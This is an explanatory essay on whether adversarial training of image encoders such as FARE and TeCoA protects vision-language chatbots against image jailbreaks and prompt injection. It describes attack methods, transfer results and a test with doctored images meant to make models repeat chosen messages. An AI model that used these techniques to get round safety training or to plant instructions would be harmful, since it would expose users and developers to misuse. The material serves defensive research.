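# Does robustness to generic perturbations transfer to goal-directed misuse attacks?

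## Attacks, defences and what a claim of robustness covers

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep behaving properly when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Most early research on it dealt with image classifiers, whose failures are easy to define, such as labelling a picture of a cat "dog". Chatbots that read images can fail in a worse way, because a doctored picture may get one to write threats or explain how to commit a crime even though its developers trained it to refuse.

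Suppose a company trains an image encoder, the component that turns a picture into vectors, so that small changes to the pixels do not alter how it classifies the picture. (FARE, an encoder trained to keep its output vectors steady under such changes, is a close real example.) The company puts the encoder in a chatbot and advertises the chatbot as resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse to produce. The encoder may have done very well in its tests, but those tests counted wrong labels, while the chatbot's buyer is worried about harmful text. The company therefore needs a further argument that accurate labelling under pixel changes makes the chatbot resistant to jailbreaks, and researchers disagree about whether there is a good one.

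Part of the difficulty is that the encoder is only one component of the chatbot, which is a vision-language model. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually build such models. They connect a ready-made language model to a ready-made image encoder, often CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The connection is a projection, a small network (in the LLaVA model a single linear layer) that converts the encoder's vectors into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted picture together with the user's request and writes the answer, including any refusal.

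### The threat model and adversarial training

A threat model specifies what a defence is supposed to withstand. It consists of the perturbation set, which is every change to an input that the defender assumes an attacker may make; the attack objective, which is the quantity the attacker optimises; and the attacker's knowledge and access. For images, the usual perturbation set lets each pixel value change by at most a budget, ε, which researchers write as a fraction of 255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker sees at most the outputs.

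The task makes sense only if there is some limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which would fool any classifier.

The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training picks the model's parameters θ so that the loss L, a measure of error, is small on average over examples x with correct labels y. Adversarial training makes the average of the *worst* loss small:

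$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here S is the perturbation set and δ is a single perturbation from it. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If training brings the inner maximum close to zero for an example, no perturbation in S fools the model on that example. This holds by definition for this S and this L.

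Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss, seen as a function of the pixels, has a great many separate peaks. Projected gradient descent approximates it. The procedure starts from a random point within the budget, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the perturbation set, a projection Π returns it to the nearest allowed point. Then the procedure repeats:

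$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

"Descent" here means descent on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. The trainer updates θ on the perturbed pictures instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

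How close this comes to the true maximum has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found local maxima that lay far apart but had nearly the same value. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones. Approximations that need less computation can fail badly. When they trained networks against a single large gradient step, the networks learned to withstand it but had no robustness to the repeated version.

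The best MNIST network in *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attack tried. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46% under the strongest attack and 87% without one. These figures apply to the perturbation budget used in training, and on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker's budget exceeded it. The 2017 abstract nevertheless described a guarantee "that would protect against any adversary". The 2018 conference version accurately narrowed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries".

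### From wrong labels to harmful text

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces an output the attacker chose in advance. A misuse attack tries to make a model produce harmful content or take harmful actions that it was trained to refuse. It fits neither description well, because many different outputs would satisfy the attacker, but most wrong outputs, such as mistaking a cat for a dog, would not.

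Two papers from June 2023 used adversarial images to make models produce harmful text. In one, Carlini and colleagues distinguished a malicious user, who jailbreaks the model and does not need to be stealthy, from a malicious third party, who hides instructions in material that the model reads for an honest user. The second kind of attack is called prompt injection. They searched for images that made a model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase, and succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Two existing text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a language model with some safety training.

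It would have been easy to conclude that Vicuna resists text. Carlini and colleagues checked by building test cases, on the older model GPT-2, for which a brute-force search had already found a working input. The better of the two text attacks solved 11% of them. The low score on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness, since the attacks missed solutions known to exist. (Their measure of success was crude in the other direction. It looked for the toxic word anywhere in the output, so a reply in which Vicuna swore and then said it was only joking counted as a win for the attacker.)

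Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, tested an attack closer to actual misuse. They optimised an image to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful requests, many on quite different subjects. The same image worked for a wide range of these requests. With the perturbation limited to 16/255, it raised MiniGPT-4's compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50% to 80%, though none of the 66 sentences gave instructions for a crime.

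It is not settled why the damage is broad. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) proposes that an added image moves the model's internal state away from the region associated with refusal, while the model still recognises the request as harmful. If that is right, the damage occurs somewhere that image classification tests do not examine.

### What the training bound leaves open

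The company's claim can now be put formally. Let the training loss be the encoder's classification loss, and let the misuse loss be the probability that the chatbot fulfils a harmful request shown alongside the picture. The developer knows that, for some small number τ,

$$\max_{\delta \in S_{\text{train}}} L_{\text{train}}(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

and would like an upper limit on

$$\max_{\delta \in S_{\text{attack}}} L_{\text{misuse}}(x+\delta).$$

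Robustness transfers when protection gained against one threat model also holds against another. Low training loss across the set S of perturbations used in training would guarantee low misuse loss under attack if S included every perturbation available to the attacker and the misuse loss were never large where the training loss was small. Without further premises such as these, low training loss does not guarantee low misuse loss.

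In the company's case, neither is safe. First, the objectives differ. A classification loss constrains only the label, but the language model takes vectors as input, and two pictures that are both classified as "cat" can still have very different vectors.

Jailbreakers and adversarial training also work with different sets of perturbations. A jailbreaker controls the picture and does not care whether it looks natural, so Qi and colleagues also ran attacks that started from random noise and had no perturbation budget. Compliance with requests for attacks on social groups then reached 79%, compared with 62% at a budget of 16/255 and 26% with a harmless picture. They doubted adversarial training as a remedy partly because it assumes small limits that do not bind such an attacker. They also thought it required too much computation for models of this size, and noted that most such defences presuppose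 a fixed list of classes. Even an attacker who keeps to small pixel changes may use a larger budget than the trainer did, and the sharp drop on the digits shows that a defence can then fail with little warning.

If the user jailbreaks the chatbot with words, the encoder plays no part, so its training is irrelevant. The attacker may also know more than the tester did. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against attacks prepared on an independently trained copy, but 46% when the attacker had the network's own weights. Reporting only the first result would have made the network look much safer than it was. The hardest test in this respect is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

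A model's tolerance of random noise does not establish that it tolerates attacks of the same size, though the two are often confused. Testing with noise measures the average effect of the allowed perturbations, whereas an attacker looks for the one with the largest effect, and the difference is large when an image has many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a model's score depends linearly on them, a random perturbation changes the score on average by about one five-hundredth as much as the worst perturbation of the same Euclidean length.

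### The baseline harm rate

Papers on misuse attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its objective. This rate can mislead on its own, because models answer some harmful requests without any attack. The share they answer without an attack is the baseline harm rate.

Suppose a chatbot answers 30 of 100 harmful requests shown with an ordinary photograph, and 40 when an adversarial image replaces the photograph. The attack success rate is 40%, but the adversarial image adds only 10 answers to the baseline of 30. A second chatbot answers 2 requests with the photograph and 32 with the adversarial image, so its attack success rate is lower even though the attack adds three times as many answers. Suppose the first chatbot's developer then installs a robust encoder, and the attack success rate falls from 40% to 30%. If the baseline is still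 30%, the attack has stopped working. But if the baseline has fallen to 20%, perhaps because the new encoder makes the chatbot worse at following requests of any sort, the attack is as effective as before.

Real results show the same pattern. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested an adversarial image on several models with the same set of harmful requests. The attack raised compliance from 80% to 88% in the version of LLaVA they used and from 14% to 60% in Qwen2.5-VL, so it had a much larger effect on Qwen2.5-VL even though LLaVA complied more often under attack. An attack can even lower compliance, yet look like a modest success if the baseline isn't reported. When Qi and colleagues replaced their image with an optimised string of text, compliance with requests about violence and crime fell from 50% to 24%.

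### Robustness transfer and attack transfer

Robustness transfer means that a model's robustness under one threat model carries over to another. The literature also uses "transfer" for attacks, when an adversarial input made for one model also works on another. Confusing the two leads people to conclude that chatbot B is robust because an image made to attack chatbot A fails on it, even though an attacker with B's weights might break B in minutes.

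It is well established that attacks transfer between image classifiers, though the success rate varies a great deal. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, prepared untargeted attacks on one network, ResNet-50, and tried them on others. A basic multi-step attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on almost every picture. It fooled VGG-16, a similar network, on 37% of pictures and a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, on 8%. One of the stronger methods raised these transfer rates to 85% and 46%.

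In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 vision-language models. Every image they optimised succeeded against the model it was made for, but hardly any affected other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the target. Optimising one image against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but did not improve transfer to a ninth. They found partial transfer only between models that started from identical weights and differed in some additional training data. In those cases, the harmfulness score of the answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model they attacked directly. These models were still not robust to goal-directed misuse, because an attacker with access to a model's weights could jailbreak it.

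*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with some of the same authors, proposes an explanation. It separates attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, and argues that models have only the input in common. The proof uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and takes its product with a fixed vector w. The second stores the vector as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and compensates by using Qᵀw in its last step. Changing x changes both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. Adding a perturbation δ to the internal vector shifts the first output by w·δ but the second by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the perturbation acts as random noise on the second network. It is as likely to help as to harm, and the average size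 of its effect, relative to the harm done to the first network, is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the length of the internal vector. With H = 4,096, that is little more than 1%.

On this account, an image acts somewhat like a perturbation of the language model's internals, even though the user supplies it as input, because each model's projection converts images in its own way. Gupta and colleagues tested this by optimising perturbations directly on the projection's output vectors, and these did transfer between models. Adversarial text strings also transferred between models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, with success rates from 0 to 100%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simplified, since real networks differ by more than a rotation. The experiments cover only models with a separate encoder and projection.

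They also raised the possibility that representations will converge as models grow, which might let image jailbreaks transfer widely. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give some reason to doubt this. They find that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, and argue that scale will not remove the mismatch because it comes from the data. Their result compares vision with language, though, so image jailbreaks could still start to transfer if different models came to encode images in the same way.

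Attackers have already made some progress without convergence. The image that Cui and colleagues made on an open model raised average compliance in three small commercial models from 20% to 32%. Attacks with a different objective transfer much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used perturbations of at most 16/255 to make ten leading commercial models describe a picture as if it showed a different scene, and succeeded in 77% of cases on average. The two studies measure different outcomes, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that attack transfer, too, depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

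## The view that a stable model resists every attacker's goal

A classification loss constrains only labels, but the language model takes vectors as input. The company with the robust encoder can answer this objection well by constraining the vectors directly. If every allowed change to a picture moves the encoder's output only slightly, the language model receives nearly the same input, and it should not matter whether the attacker wanted a wrong label, a link to a fraudulent website or instructions for a crime.

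This argument has three premises. First, an attacker who alters an image can influence the answer only through the encoder's representation of that image. Second, training keeps this representation nearly unchanged under every perturbation in the set. Third, a small change in the representation causes only a small change in the answer, whatever the attacker's goal. If all three are true, robustness transfers to every attack objective, including those the developer never thought of.

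Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues built the encoder FARE on this reasoning in *Robust CLIP* (2024). In the abstract, they claim "robustness on all vision down-stream tasks" that rely on CLIP, so their results are a good test of the reasoning.

### TeCoA and FARE

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space. To classify a picture x, a developer writes one caption t_k for each class k ("A photo of a cat") and picks the class with the highest score f_k(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)), the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the caption's vector.

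TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, is the older of two methods for making φ robust. It applies ordinary adversarial training to this classifier:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x_i+\delta)}}$$

The fraction is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, so the loss is small when that probability is high. The captions come from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

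Schlarmann and colleagues object that this training uses only the captions on the list, so it may badly distort how the encoder represents everything else. They also point out that cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length. Training could therefore rescale each picture's vector by a different factor without changing the loss, but LLaVA uses the vectors without normalizing their lengths.

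FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) drops the captions. An embedding is the vector an encoder produces, and FARE compares the embedding of the perturbed picture with the one that the original encoder φ_Org gave the clean picture:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

During training, an attack pushes the embedding as far as it can from its original position, and the trainer then adjusts the encoder to bring it back. The formula contains no label, class list or question, so it doesn't favour any one use of the encoder. Because δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations, the loss also keeps the embeddings of clean pictures near their original positions, so a developer can put the new encoder into a finished chatbot without retraining the rest. For the same reason, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and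 colleagues (2025) later used this loss for CLIP's text encoder in *Robustness in Both Domains*, with single-character changes as the perturbations.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained one version of each encoder at a budget of 2/255 (FARE-2 and TeCoA-2) and another at 4/255 (FARE-4 and TeCoA-4). Training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. On 13 classification datasets not used in the training, the original encoder averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean pictures, FARE-4 61.1% and TeCoA-4 54.2%. Attacks at 4/255 reduced the original's accuracy to zero, FARE-4's to 32.4% and TeCoA-4's to 31.9%. FARE's advantage over TeCoA is thus mostly its higher accuracy on clean pictures. Researchers still use both methods as baselines, for instance in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

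### From a small displacement to a small change in output

For classification, the step from a steady embedding to a steady output has a proof. Schlarmann and colleagues showed that for any picture x and caption t,

$$|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t))| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right) \|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

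where φ_FT is the fine-tuned encoder. They stated the theorem for two encoders and one clean picture, to show that fine-tuning preserves classification. But the proof works for any two vectors, so φ_FT(x+δ) may stand in for φ_FT(x), and the theorem then covers attacks as well.

The proof starts by scaling both image vectors to length 1. The difference between the two cosines is then the inner product of the unit-length text vector and the difference between the scaled image vectors, so it cannot exceed the length of that difference. The displacement enters the bound on this length twice, once as the distance between the original vectors and once as the difference in their lengths. The second is never greater than the first, so the bound has a factor of 2.

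Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and an attack displaces it by 0.5. No cosine can change by more than (2/10) × 0.5 = 0.1. If the cosine for "cat" exceeds the cosine for "dog" by more than 0.2, the attack cannot reverse their order, even if it lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The same holds for every possible caption, which is a premise of the stability argument.

Real displacements are much larger than in this example. On 500 ImageNet pictures attacked at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 903.8 for undefended CLIP and 81.9 for FARE-4. FARE-4's figure is eleven times smaller, but it still corresponds to a distance of about 9. If the embeddings had length 10, the theorem would allow a cosine to change by 1.8, which is most of the range from −1 to 1. Restoring the limit of 0.1 would require embeddings of length 180 or so. Schlarmann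 and colleagues do not report the length of the embeddings. More than half of the 81.9 is present before any attack, because FARE-4's embeddings of clean pictures are already at an average squared distance of 47.6 from the originals.

It is hard to reduce the displacement much further without making the encoder worse in other ways. An encoder that gave every picture the same vector would have no displacement, but it would be useless. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) reports that FARE's loss makes early training unstable and sharply reduces clean accuracy at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. Its remedy is to limit the squared distance that a clean picture's embedding may move to at most ρ times the embedding's original squared length. This keeps every cosine on clean pictures within 2√ρ of its old value. One of the paper's main demonstrations uses a ρ of 0.1, which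 permits a change of up to 0.63, and lowering ρ made the encoder less robust.

A chatbot does not compare cosines, so the argument needs a further step. Let u be the set of vectors that the encoder passes on, and let P_u be the probability distribution over the chatbot's possible answers to some fixed request. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. Suppose there is a number K, a Lipschitz constant, such that for all u and v

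$$\text{TV}(P_u, P_v) \le K \|u - v\|_2$$

If no attack moves the vectors by more than r, then no attack can raise the probability of any set of answers by more than Kr. The set might be all captions that mention a giraffe, or all replies that help with a crime. With Kr = 0.05, a chatbot that complies with a harmful request 2% of the time would comply at most 7% of the time under attack. This is the strongest form of the stability view because the same bound applies to every goal.

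Nobody knows K for a chatbot like LLaVA. The projection between encoder and language model is the easy part to bound. If it is linear, it can stretch a displacement by at most its largest singular value. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, measured the smallest singular value in LLaVA-1.5 as 0.597, so at least that fraction of any displacement reaches the language model. This lower limit is useful to an attacker, but a defender needs an upper limit that covers the whole language model as well as the projection.

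The obvious way to bound how much a model can amplify a displacement is to bound each layer and multiply. A language model of LLaVA's size has 32 layers, and if each could double a displacement, the product would be over four billion. The true constant may be far smaller, but experiments can only give a lower bound on it, since an untested pair of inputs may be worse. Shifts can also accumulate over a long answer. A 1% shift in the distribution of each word can add up to a 63% shift over 100 words. And if the chatbot always chooses the most likely word, its output can jump when two candidates are nearly tied. A tiny displacement may then decide whether a reply begins with a refusal, which affects the words that follow.

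### The vectors that LLaVA reads

Even if K were known, the argument would be incomplete for LLaVA, because FARE's loss and LLaVA's language model use different outputs of the encoder. The encoder divides a picture into patches (256 at the usual resolution) and produces one vector for each patch, called a patch token, and one for the whole picture, called the class token. CLIP classifies with the class token, and LLaVA's language model uses the patch tokens. Schlarmann and colleagues computed FARE's loss on the class token alone because including the patch tokens took more memory and brought no improvement in early experiments.

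LLaVA takes its vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. It also seems to leave out the class token, since its default setting in vLLM, a program for running language models, passes on one vector fewer than the encoder produces. The training therefore limits the movement of a vector that the language model never receives. It surely steadies the patch tokens too, because the last layer computes the class token from them. But the patch tokens could still move in ways that cancel out in the class token, and the loss would not penalize those movements.

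Mei and colleagues provide evidence that this matters. They attacked the encoder's output directly by turning its vectors away from their original directions, then measured LLaVA's captions with CIDEr, which scores agreement with human-written captions. The clean score on COCO photographs was 115.5. Attacking the class token at a budget of 2/255 lowered it to 43.6, and attacking the patch tokens at the same budget lowered it to 10.8. They also derived a limit on how much of a disturbance aimed at the class token reaches the patch tokens, roughly 3/√n for n patches, or 19% for 256. This figure is rough because the derivation assumes nearly even attention across patches and treats a single layer. Still, it suggests that FARE trains the encoder against a weaker disturbance than someone attacking LLaVA would choose.

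The same experiments also support the stability view by showing how much of a vision-language model depends on its encoder. Mei and colleagues' VEAttack does not use the language model, the user's question or any correct answers. Yet at 4/255 it lowered caption scores on COCO by 94.5% on average across three models, and accuracy on questions about text in pictures by 75.7%. It also made models report objects that were not there. The attack kept the right caption out of first place in over 99% of searches when used on CLIP alone, and at 2/255 it disrupted a system for locating described objects.

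An attack tailored to one task did less damage on other tasks. Images optimised to spoil LLaVA's answers on a question-answering benchmark left its COCO caption score at 58.5, while VEAttack's images lowered it to 7.1. Mei and colleagues also tried including the language model in the attack, but this nearly quadrupled the running time and hardly changed the results.

So a large disturbance of the encoder is enough to damage almost anything built on it, and a developer who wants to protect many tasks at once has good reason to start with the encoder. But the stability argument depends on a small disturbance damaging nothing, which does not follow. Mei and colleagues also measured lost performance and deliberately excluded harmful outputs, and a model that loses the ability to describe a photograph does not thereby become more likely to write threats.

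### The targeted-caption test

The best evidence for the stability view comes from attacks with a specific goal. Schlarmann and colleagues imagined a third party who spreads doctored pictures online to make other people's chatbots repeat a chosen message. They tested six messages, including a false claim about vaccines, advice to sell one's stocks, an insult and a command to make an assistant send an email. For each message, they took 25 pictures and ran 10,000 iterations of a gradient attack on LLaVA with each encoder. An attack counted as a success only if the exact message appeared in the output.

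| Encoder in LLaVA | Successes at 2/255 | Successes at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| TeCoA-2 | 0 of 150 | 5 of 150 (3.3%) |
| FARE-2 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 150 (2.0%) |
| TeCoA-4 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| FARE-4 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

Neither training method used these messages or any text generation, so robustness did transfer from one attack objective to another. The attack was also strong. With only 500 iterations, it would have succeeded against the original encoder in 59.3% of cases at 2/255, and part of the defence's apparent success would have been due to a weak attack. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 150 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

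TeCoA-4 also blocked every message, though it was trained with a classification loss and its embeddings lie far from CLIP's original ones (an average squared distance of 292.7 on clean pictures). Staying close to CLIP's embeddings, the usual explanation, therefore can't be what stopped the attacks. It does improve the answers. In the published examples, LLaVA with FARE-4 described the attacked pictures about as well as the clean ones, while with TeCoA-4 it described a train as a bus.

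An attacker who wants an exact sentence has to move the model a long way, however, because "Sell your stocks" is a very unlikely description of a train. FARE-4 did much less well when Schlarmann and colleagues tried only to make the answers worse, with attacks that stayed within the training budget. LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 102.4 to 57.1 under attacks at 2/255 and to 40.9 at 4/255, and its accuracy on general questions about pictures fell from 68.3% to 30.5% at 4/255. The defence clearly helped, since the scores fell almost to zero with the original encoder, but both scores still fell by more than half at 4/255, so the answers did not stay nearly unchanged.

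The direction of the movement seems to matter as well as its size. Against LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, VEAttack at 8/255 lowered the COCO score to 48.6. Schlarmann and colleagues' attack, which used gradients from the whole chatbot, did more damage with half that budget. The comparison is imperfect, since their attack tried up to five reference captions for each picture and kept the most damaging result. But the result is what we would expect if the language model is much more sensitive to some small movements than to others, and an attacker with the weights can look for the ones that do the most damage.

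Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. They argue that minimising distance alone leaves FARE exposed to attacks on the match between picture and text. They therefore add a second loss that pulls each attacked picture towards its own caption and away from others. In one of their examples, LLaVA with a FARE encoder describes a construction crane as a giraffe under a 2/255 attack. They also say that TeCoA's robustness is limited to classification, but the targeted-caption test contradicts this.

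### Where the guarantee stops

The premise that an attacker acts only through the image's representation holds when a third party doctors an image and an honest user supplies the rest of the conversation, but not when a jailbreaker also writes the request. Abad Rocamora and colleagues likewise found that only CLIP models with both a robust image encoder and a robust text encoder withstood attacks on both kinds of input. One response is to seek stability further inside the system, as in latent adversarial training, which perturbs a language model's internal activations.

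The requirement that the representation stay still always applies to a particular set of perturbations. FARE-2 kept 43.1% accuracy on the 13 datasets under attacks at 2/255 but 20.5% at 4/255. Some protection thus remains beyond the trained budget of 2/255, but the training loss no longer limits how far the representation moves. A developer concerned about a different kind of perturbation has to train for it. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this for models that control robots, training against adversarial patches, which are patterns that cover part of the view. The method is nearly the same as FARE's and keeps the embeddings of perturbed images close to the original embeddings of the clean images, but it generates patches instead of faint changes to every pixel.

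Robust encoders can also help attackers disrupt models that use other encoders. Mei and colleagues found that images made to disturb a FARE encoder transfer unusually well. At a perturbation size of 16/255, these images cut the caption score of MiniGPT-4, which has a different encoder, from 96.7 to 8.9, while images made on ordinary CLIP cut it only to 55.2. They attribute this to the robust encoder's resistance to small, model-specific changes, which forces the attack to find changes that disturb other encoders too.

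The greatest limitation of stability against misuse is that it only keeps the chatbot's answer close to the one it would have given to the unperturbed picture, and that answer may already be harmful. Even a perfectly stable encoder therefore does not change the baseline harm rate.

The third-party attacker in the targeted-caption test had to stay close to an innocent-looking photograph, so the defence had a clean answer to preserve. A jailbreaker has no such limit and can search for a picture that makes compliance more likely without being perturbed. A limit on how much a small change to a picture can alter the output can be extended to larger changes by adding up small steps, but going from a black picture to a white one takes 64 steps of 4/255, and the limit grows with each step. This also requires the encoder to be stable at every picture along the way, and FARE's training used only photographs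 and their near neighbours. Schlarmann and colleagues tested jailbreak images on their encoders with encouraging results, but warned that this preliminary evaluation "might overestimate robustness".

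## The view that a defence covers only the attack it was trained on

On the stability argument, the attacker's goal doesn't matter. Critics of the transfer claim point out that adversarial training corrects only the failures its own attack finds. Other failures don't count toward the training loss, so the network could become more vulnerable to them while the loss keeps falling.

A more pessimistic version of the view is that training a network to resist one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Suppose an attacker alters colours during training. The network learns to disregard colour and rely more on outlines, so an attacker who warps the outlines does more damage than before. If this happens often, the company with the robust encoder should expect no protection against jailbreaks, and its chatbot may even have become easier to attack in ways nobody tested.

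### Trade-offs between types of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple setting. They compared two limits on a perturbation. An L∞ budget limits the largest change to any single number in the input, as the pixel budgets described so far do. An L1 budget limits the total size of all the changes, so an attacker can make large changes to a few numbers or small changes to many.

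Each input in their model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The feature x₀ is strong because it usually equals the label. Each of the other features is weak because it is random noise with a tiny shift η towards the label, but together they are informative. For example, with p₀ = 95%, d = 10,000 and α = 2, the shift η is 0.02. When the label is +1, the weak features then add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and their sum has the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

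Now let an L∞ attacker change every feature by up to 2η = 0.04, and let an L1 attacker make changes that total 2. The accuracy of a classifier depends entirely on which features it uses:

| Classifier uses | No attack | L∞ budget of 0.04 | L1 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The L∞ attacker barely moves the strong feature, x₀, but shifts all 10,000 weak ones past zero, which changes their average sum from 200 to −200. The L1 attacker can use its whole budget to flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but the same budget would lower the sum of the weak features by only 2.

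Even a classifier that combines both kinds of feature has this problem. When the L∞ attacker lowers each weak feature of an input labelled +1 by 2η, the weak features have mean −η, while x₀ is still +1 with probability p₀. When the L1 attacker reverses the sign of x₀ in an input labelled −1, which uses its full budget of 2, the weak features also have mean −η and x₀ is also +1 with probability p₀. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution, so any classifier answers +1 equally often on both, and each answer is right for one label and wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The classifier's error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 1/2, which is no better than always answering +1.

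Tramèr and Boneh also proved a nearly equal trade-off between robustness to L∞ changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts of a picture. A classifier that relies on one strong feature fails when the attacker moves that feature. If it instead ignores the places the feature could move to, it has to rely on weak features, which L∞ changes overwhelm. They note that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the proof does not necessarily show that such failures are inevitable in practice.

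The added error was smaller on real pictures. Networks trained on whichever of several perturbation types did the most damage to each picture usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against a single type, both on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on the photographs of CIFAR-10. The exception was a digit network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together (an L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change). It seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that do not use gradients. Training had produced gradient masking, in which an attacker can no longer use a network's gradients to find its failures, although the failures remain.

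A network that resists two types of perturbation separately can still be vulnerable to an attacker who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh found that faint pixel changes combined with a small rotation caused more errors than either alone.

### Elastic deformations and fog

A larger experiment from the same year found that robustness to one type of attack sometimes transferred only weakly to other types and sometimes reduced robustness to them. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. Three types limited the size of the pixel changes, measured by the L∞, L2 or L1 norm. A fourth limited changes to the coefficients that JPEG compression computes from a picture. The fifth was elastic deformation, which shifts pixels smoothly, as if the picture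 were printed on rubber and stretched. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

Comparing such different attacks is difficult because their budgets have no common unit. If a network trained on elastic deformations does badly against an L2 attack, the L2 budget may have been too large. Kang and colleagues therefore trained and tested at six or seven budgets for each type, from nearly harmless to severe, and drew only conclusions that did not depend on how budgets compared across types.

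One such conclusion was that elastic training at budgets of 4 or more, on a scale from 0.25 to 16, generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size and lowered it against every other type of attack. Rescaling the budgets can't explain this result, since the same training moved accuracy in opposite directions. A test at a single budget would have missed it. Training at large budgets often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which may account for part of the loss, and Kang and colleagues were not confident that their elastic attack found the worst deformations even with 100 steps. Still, a developer who tested these networks only with elastic attacks would have recorded an improvement.

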